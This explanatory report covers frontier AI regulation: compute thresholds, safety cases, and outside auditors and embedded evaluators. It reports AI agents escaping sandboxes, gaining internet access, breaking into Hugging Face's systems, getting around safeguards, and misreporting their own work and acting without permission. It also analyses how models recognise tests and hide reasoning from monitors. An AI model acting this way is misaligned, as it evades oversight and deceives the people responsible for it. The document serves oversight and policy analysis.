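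Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces the 10^26 threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order. The number was not derived from evidence of danger, and no model had reached it when the order was issued. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold therefore covers more companies each year, including some well behind the leaders.

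Lawyers can also argue about which computation counts toward the threshold. Suppose the final training run takes 9 × 10^25 operations, and the developer used another 3 × 10^25 to have an older model write the training data. The total is above the threshold only if generating the data counts. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, or runs that fail and have to restart. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting data curation and any "teacher" model that a developer uses to train a smaller one. It warns that leaving out repeated computation and abandoned branches would let developers hide much of their work. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that states could answer such questions differently, so that the same model would be covered in one state but not in another.

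### What a compute threshold misses

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did better on many tasks when given more time to reason, and computation during use doesn't count towards a training threshold. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that training o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. They also ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train.

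Distillation produces a similar gap. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large one, and the student acquires much of the large model's skill at a fraction of the cost. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the American threshold. New York's original act covered distilled models, but Maldonado notes that the March 2026 amendments removed that coverage. A regulator could close part of the gap by adding the large model's training compute to the student's. This works when one company trains both models, but is harder when the student learns from answers that its developer collected from a competitor's product.

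The rules partly cover models that a company keeps for its own use. The state laws apply once training begins, and large developers must assess the risks of internal use and send summaries to the state. However, a developer must publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which the statutes define as making it available to a third party. A frontier developer with revenue under $500 million could use its best model internally for a year without publishing anything about it.

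A developer can also use a covered model internally to produce an uncovered one. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that uses its frontier model to find a more efficient design. The next model is just as capable but takes less computation to train, so it falls below the compute threshold. Lawmakers could extend coverage to any model that a covered model helped to design, but they would have to decide how much help is enough. Since AI now assists with much of the programming at these companies, a loose definition would include nearly everything they build.

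The remaining weakness is verification, because developers of closed models usually keep both the parameter count and the number of training tokens secret, and there are no reliable public estimates for the closed models of 2026. Even for o1 and o3, Ball and Ramakrishnan could not establish whether training had passed 10^26 operations. For o1-mini, they relied on a Microsoft paper's figure of about 100 billion parameters, which Microsoft may have released by accident and which may be wrong. By the usual formula, a model of that size would have needed about 167 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

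New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement. The statement must give names, addresses, owners and contacts. It does not have to give training compute, although the office that runs the scheme may ask for more information. The office should ask for training compute, because otherwise a company that has wrongly decided it is below the threshold will not appear on the list.

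### Revenue, spending and the whole company

Revenue is much easier to verify than compute, since companies already keep audited accounts. But it is a poor measure of danger, and the three states use it only as a second filter after compute. A company with $5 billion from investors and no product could train a model far above 10^26 operations and face only the lighter duties. The law also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue passes $500 million in February does not become a large frontier developer until the following January.

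Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes an earlier version of the act that used a different measure. It applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A company funded by investors would have been covered once it had spent that much, even if it had no customers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and regulate the developer as a whole. In their sample wording, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the amount as an illustration. A covered company has duties for everything it does at the frontier, whichever model is involved.

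They compare this with the regulation of banks. The law supervises the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory. AI developers resemble banks in this respect, because they keep changing their models and the systems around them. Some of the dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A rival state might steal a powerful training method, an employee might sabotage the safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to restrain them.

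Regulating the company also avoids the awkward task of defining a "new model". A rule that requires a report on each new model has to distinguish it from an old model with additional training or better tools. Under the entity-based approach, the developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capability it had found, and also before making a particularly risky decision.

A company could try to avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue together. A company might find it easier to record training costs as ordinary product engineering, so the statute would need strict accounting rules.

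A more serious difficulty is that a developer that spends little may still build something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. They discuss a compromise in which one model above 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the rules. The state laws already do this in part, because they require a large developer's framework to cover its internal governance and the security of its unreleased models.

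### Tested capability

Regulators could instead apply the rules to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests, whatever it cost to train. This is the most direct approach, and it would cover o1-mini or a distilled model if either could do serious harm. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on capability and update it regularly. She points out that the EU defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Models above the EU's compute threshold are presumed to have these capabilities, but a developer can rebut that presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

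Rules triggered only by capability would apply too late, though. Dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, so a developer could not know when training began whether it was covered. Experts also disagree about which tests to trust. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one.

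This incentive largely disappears if the rules use compute or spending to determine who must run the tests, and use the results only to set how strict the safeguards must be. A company could still test half-heartedly, but it could not escape the rules by not testing. The state laws have a weak version of this arrangement, in which large developers must describe the capability thresholds they use but choose those thresholds themselves.

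### Models with public weights

The state laws apply when a developer publishes a model's weights. They define deployment to include making a model available for copying and modification, so the developer must publish its report by the time it releases the weights. A stricter law could require testing and approval at the same point.

Since nobody can recall the copies after that, a regulator has fewer options. It can fine the developer for misleading statements, require reports of serious incidents and, if the law gives it the power, hold back the next version. The California and New York laws define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute. Someone who removes a model's safeguards with a little extra training uses a tiny fraction of that amount, so these laws don't seem to cover them.

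Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability will usually appear first in a model that its developer can still monitor and withdraw. How much time this gives regulators depends on the length of the lag. With a six-month lag, an ability that testers discover in a closed model in January could be free to download in July, before most agencies could finish writing a rule. A lag of two years would leave time to legislate. The lag also depends on the test, and an open model might trail by a year in mathematics but only by weeks in the area of biology that worries a regulator.

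Governments can use the time to prepare. If dangerous capabilities are about to spread widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence. They are wary of the alternative, strict limits on who may possess or use a powerful model, because it would threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without close international cooperation.

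### The case for a narrow scope and the case against it

California's legislature wrote SB 53 to monitor frontier AI development while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A startup with ten employees can't easily write risk frameworks, and requiring it to do so would reduce the competition large companies face. Regulators also have few technical experts, and those experts would learn more from studying five leading developers closely than from reading 200 sets of documents.

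Texas's HB 1709 shows how far a broad law could reach. The bill, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that affected decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan read it as meaning that a business that merely advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* argues that rules for the largest models also affect startups that build on them. That is plausible if developers pass on their compliance costs or delay releases, but the startups do not have to do the paperwork themselves.

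The case against a narrow scope is that dangerous models may increasingly fall below the compute threshold. As training becomes more efficient, abilities that once needed 10^26 operations will need fewer, and a small company or a criminal group may be able to afford to train a model that has them. A developer can also design a model to stay just under the threshold. SB 53 itself includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

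One partial remedy is to give developers below the threshold a much smaller duty. For example, anyone about to publish the weights of a model that does well on general benchmarks could be required to test whether it helps people make biological weapons, using a free test supplied by the government. This would cost a startup far less than a full risk framework, and it would apply to the releases where mistakes are hardest to reverse.

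The other remedy is to change the thresholds, and the laws differ on who can do that. The European Commission can change its thresholds itself to reflect better algorithms and hardware. California's Department of Technology must deliver its first review by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists which companies the policy should cover among the choices California still has to make.

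## Risk assessments and safety cases before training and use

Once the rules cover a developer, it has to show that its model is safe enough to train and use. Many leading companies already do some of this under frontier safety frameworks, their own written policies on which dangers to test for and what to do if a test finds one. The three early policies that METR compared all set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards fell short. But companies chose these conditions themselves and can change them.

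### From a list of threats to a decision

A developer begins by listing the ways its model could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for choosing which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that the model adds to the dangers people already face, and the harm must be either instant or impossible to undo. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It left several others for further research, including models that work alone for long periods and models that undermine their safeguards.

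Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense, because without a test no one can tell whether a threshold has been crossed. But this criterion also lets a company put off dealing with the dangers it understands least. In 2026, OpenAI had to restrict its models after long-running agents got around their safeguards. This problem combined two of the areas OpenAI had left for research a year earlier.

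The next step is to set a threshold for each risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with Critical capability could open new routes. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Critical threshold therefore works like the red line on the Shanghai graph, in that a developer may keep the model if it adds enough protection.

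Then the developer tests the model. Testers need to find out what it can do at its best, which usually means giving it good tools and switching off its refusals, because an attacker might do the same. Even a well-run test can be hard to interpret. Suppose 40 volunteers try a harmless laboratory task with the model's help, and another 40 with only a search engine. Fourteen succeed with the model (35%) and eight without it (20%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +34 percentage points, so the model may make no difference or may more than double the success rate. As with the Shanghai laboratory's "not ruled out" result, the decision would depend on who has the burden of proof.

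Safeguards have to match the danger. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five current practices: filtering training data, adjusting the model's behaviour after training, monitoring use, restricting access, and running tests before release to guide the other four. If a model could help criminals break into computers, its developer can limit the relevant features to verified security staff. That restriction doesn't stop a model from breaking into computers on its own initiative, a danger that calls for isolation and close monitoring. Monitoring and access limits also stop working once someone steals the model's weights.

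Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" leaves them a lot of discretion. A regulator could ask them to estimate the likelihood of a serious accident in writing, and later compare the estimates with what happened.

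A developer has to repeat these steps before training, before internal deployment and before release, because the model changes and gains access to more each time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each move to a new stage. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The early reviews matter more than they used to. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model.

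### A small safety case for internal use

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. A safety case has to connect results to a conclusion, whereas a risk assessment can be little more than a collection of results. This connection lets a reviewer look for faulty steps in the reasoning.

Suppose a company wants 500 of its programmers to use an unreleased coding model. The main claim of its safety case might be that the model will not cause serious harm if they use it on internal code, without internet access, for the next three months. This claim is deliberately narrow and doesn't cover use by customers, a retrained version, or a model with a web browser.

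The company now has to break this claim into parts it can check. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, would assess whether its models could covertly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine. These claims fit the coding model well, and the table adds two more about containing and stopping it. All the evidence in the table is made up.

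| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward the model for working against its developers | Staff reviewed a sample of the training tasks and scores | The sample may have missed the tasks that did |
| Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour | 1,000 simulated work sessions with no serious incident | The model may have recognised the tests |
| The model has not attempted it in real use | Logs from a two-week trial with 20 programmers | Two weeks is too short to reveal rare behaviour |
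| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it | Monitors flagged 190 of 200 staged incidents | Real incidents may be harder to spot than staged ones |
| The model cannot reach anything outside its sandbox | A separate team spent a month trying to break out and failed | The model may find a gap that the team missed |
| Staff can stop the model in time | Staff shut it down within a minute in every drill | Some harm takes less than a minute |

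A thousand clean sessions sound reassuring, but they don't show that the true rate of incidents is zero. If the model caused an incident in 0.3% of sessions, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 tests would still be about 5%:

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

At 95% confidence, the tests therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%. If each of the 500 programmers runs ten sessions a day for 60 working days, there will be 300,000 sessions, and a rate of 0.3% would mean 900 incidents. If the monitors catch 95% of them, as they did with the staged ones, 45 would go unnoticed. To reduce that worst case to one unnoticed incident, the company would need about 45,000 clean test sessions.

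A reviewer who did this calculation would probably refuse the request for 500 programmers and allow a longer trial with 20. At the same daily rate, those 20 would run 12,000 sessions in three months, and the worst case would fall to about two unnoticed incidents. The reviewer should also write down what would end the approval, such as retraining, a new tool or any serious incident. The argument still has a gap, because the third sub-claim depends on records of real use. Those don't exist before the first trial, so the company has to approve that trial on thinner evidence.

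OpenAI ran into this problem with a model it had built to work for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited use inside the company revealed failures that its tests had missed, including actions outside the sandbox. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews a whole session, since a series of steps can be harmful even when each looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That is encouraging, although it is stronger evidence about failures OpenAI already knew of than about new ones.

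### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

AI models can cause trouble before they go on sale. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI later halted training and testing of its most capable models because one of them had briefly gained internet access.

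OpenAI responded on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

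The technical part covers the model's behaviour, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes how developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating. They would also track how often a model recognises a test and set a level at which this blocks further progress. The automatic graders that score a model's work would not see its step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. Developers would also attack their own sandboxes to find gaps and keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.

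Under the proposal, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of training would answer in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The proposal also covers investigating misaligned behaviour after it happens.

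The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so a company that followed them would still need other safety cases before using or releasing the model. They also give vetoes only to company employees. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi says he would ideally also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He also wants an attempt at harmful behaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He thinks OpenAI's list would be far better than current practice, but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

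OpenAI has since put part of the idea into effect. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case. How much this protects people depends on how often the approvers reject a safety case. To judge that, outsiders would need to see the rejections as well as the approvals.

### What the law already requires

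California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests its models against its thresholds, chooses safeguards and uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a significant change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. Its report on each new model must summarise its risk assessment.

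The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Companies choose their own capability thresholds, so a company could set them very high and still comply. Ziosi and her co-authors defend this approach as a way to gather evidence. They say the law lets companies design their own practices because companies have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. Legislators can then write later rules with a better idea of what works.

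The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers in more detail how a company reaches its decision. Developers that sign the code must assess at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must define in advance what level of each risk they will accept, with a margin for error. Before they put a model on the European market, they send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the remaining risk and describes what would make the justification invalid. This report is the closest thing to a safety case in any of these rules. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

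OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy both California and the EU. The framework applies to models that the company has deployed externally, and to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. That looks narrower than California's SB 53, which mentions this danger as one example of the catastrophic risks of internal use. California should ask OpenAI how it deals with the others.

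Neither set of rules requires a developer to get permission before it starts training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since put risk assessment first among five principles for new legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### How company thresholds have worked

GPT-6 Astra was the first serious test of OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the model might have reached that threshold for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. Staff were expected to pause any activity that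 set off a serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The threshold delayed costly work and led to stricter controls. But the release began less than four weeks after the warning on 7 August, and OpenAI set the threshold, interpreted the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company would also revise its rules.

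OpenAI did withhold the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In an interview quoted by thezvi, its head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Tests of behaviour led to this decision, not a capability threshold, which suggests that a framework built around capabilities alone would miss some good reasons to stop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model would not have been good for users, so there was also a commercial reason to withhold it, which made the decision fairly easy.

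Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological weapons show how much a risk assessment depends on where a company sets its thresholds. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged the model to be below its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only the second would have a very different idea of the danger.

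Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do when safeguards fall short. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison, quotes the company's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them. At that time, Anthropic also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

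A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the public may end up no safer. But every company can reason this way, and if they all do, none will stop. Companies are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the new policy withdraws the promise to pause when it would be most useful. In November Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

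OpenAI similarly cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This is a good argument for putting the duty in law, at least among the companies the law can reach, because a pause puts a developer at less of a disadvantage if its rivals face the same rule.

### Why the evidence is weak

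All of these decisions depend on tests, and some tests have become too easy. METR measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had already scored at least 16 hours. A test like this can still show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not that it is safely below a high one. The developer then has to build a harder test or assume that the model has passed the high threshold.

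Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In one experimental training run at OpenAI in 2025, the rate of recognition rose from 2% to 20.6%. Suppose that a model does something seriously wrong in 1% of real sessions but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, testers will measure a rate of about 0.8%, close to the true 1%. If it recognises 95%, they will measure 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. An average recognition rate can also mislead, because the most dangerous situations are often the hardest to stage convincingly.

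Developers have been able to compensate partly by reading a model's reasoning, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Such monitoring is becoming harder as models advance. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed shared limits on capability that developers could pass only after showing sufficient safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether developers can still monitor a model reliably.

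OpenAI suggests setting that limit using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and because it changes gradually, it should take longer to saturate than a fixed set of exam questions. But developers can compare their figures fairly only if they use the same text and count tokens in the same way. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss the kind of training that has caused OpenAI the most trouble.

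A model that recognizes tests and hides its reasoning can undermine several parts of a safety case at once. In the coding example, the estimate of 45 unnoticed incidents assumed that monitors would catch 95% of the 900 total. If the model concealed its reasoning in exactly the sessions where it did harm, the monitors might miss nearly all 900, and staff would have had no warning from the clean test results. Sandboxes and shutdown drills are more reliable because staff can check them without trusting the model to be honest, although OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not depend on sandboxes alone. Until the tests improve, a developer can often do more for safety by proposing a shorter trial with fewer users and less access.

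## Independent auditors and evaluators inside the company

A developer writes its own safety case, runs most of the supporting tests and decides which results to include. Outsiders can check that work by auditing whether the company follows its own framework, testing a model themselves, or working inside the company with continuing access. Each check needs a different kind of access, and a company can pass one and fail the others.

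### What each check can establish

An audit compares what a company did with what it promised. The auditor mainly needs interviews with the people involved and records, such as unredacted risk assessments and notes of who approved a release. With this evidence, an auditor can find that the company skipped a test or released a model before anyone signed it off, but can't show that the company's promises were good enough. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

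Outsiders who test a model need access to it, preferably in several versions. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a version without guardrails, and access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier tests treated models like chatbots, but an agent also needs tools.

One clear success proves that a model has a dangerous ability, but finding none doesn't rule it out, because better tools or another week of testing might have produced one. A model may also behave differently depending on who appears to be using it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit lab, that kept the tasks the same and changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more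 cautious answers to users who appeared to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

An embedded evaluator can follow a training run as it happens and ask engineers what worries them, and may therefore find problems nobody thought to report. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all. In his view, giving an auditor a million documents achieves no more than giving them none. But an embedded evaluator can't rule out deliberate concealment as long as the company decides which systems and staff they see.

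The findings from any of these checks may be accurate but not apply to the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls this an abstraction error. An auditor might approve a public chatbot without seeing an internal version with wider permissions, or the company might give the chatbot a new tool a week after the audit. A company might also protect its public service well but store its weights carelessly. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

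### Levels of assurance

An earlier scheme, which Jakob Mökander and colleagues proposed in 2023, divides audits by what they examine. A governance audit covers the company that builds a model, a model audit covers the model before release, and an application audit covers a product that uses it. If a hospital builds a chatbot on someone else's model, for example, the application audit would check the advice it gives patients. This scheme helps divide the work, but readers can't use it to judge how far to trust the result, because one governance audit might rest on a week of interviews and another on a year.

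*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how confident the auditor can be in its conclusions, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company is unsafe.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Undisclosed systems; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
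| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, plus logs, full safety cases and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs; problems in areas not sampled; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
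| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest practical difference is between the first two levels. An AAL-1 auditor relies mostly on what the company says, while an AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought the two highest levels might become possible during 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

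The costs are rough estimates, and nobody has yet shown how much more a higher-level audit finds in practice. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if governments adopted the plan.

### The Illinois and California measures

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The wording that Illinois shares with California's SB 53 does not let an auditor block a release, so a bad report would matter mainly through publicity and any later action by the state. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as how a company approves releases. It would miss a model that the company trained, used and replaced between audits, unless the auditor also checked old records.

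The 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed voluntary certification. The attorney general would approve private bodies to certify models, and developers of certified models would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries. A developer that failed certification would lack this protection but could still sell its model. The protection would give companies a reason to take part, but they could choose the most lenient certifier.

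AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require auditors to register with a state agency before doing certain audits, and would let the public report misconduct to the agency. A regulator can use the register to see who is doing audits, but registration doesn't establish that they are competent.

Brundage and colleagues set out terms that such laws could adopt. Only accredited bodies would conduct audits at AAL-2 and above, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay for them. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the board, and in some cases a regulator, would see everything. Brundage and colleagues say less about what should happen to a company that fails an audit, beyond possible pressure from insurers and government buyers. A law could require the company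 to fix each serious finding by a deadline and the auditor to check that it has.

Federal law may also come to require audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that leading proposals in Congress include continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, though lawmakers have not agreed on a bill.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

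Companies have begun to let evaluators in voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei cited the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while Anthropic chose its own evaluators and no law stops it from ending their access.

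By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and computers at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic can redact narrowly defined information at the upper two tiers, but the evaluators may object in public. In November, Amodei called for legislation to cover audits and embedded evaluators.

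OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. The table combines OpenAI's announcement, as thezvi quotes it, with Reuters' account of Anthropic's arrangements.

| Assessor and company | Task | Main limits |
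|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
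| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; the two sides have not agreed the scope of a second study |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inside of models to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

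Critics of OpenAI's programme said it fell far short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

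The rule on conversations is particularly restrictive for an assessor whose job is to find what management has missed. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can still tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the first task on Amodei's list.

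The best-known results so far come from separate or earlier work. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week pilot in July and August. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI, where both worked under escort on computers that stayed on the premises. They found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own authority and did not verify its fixes.

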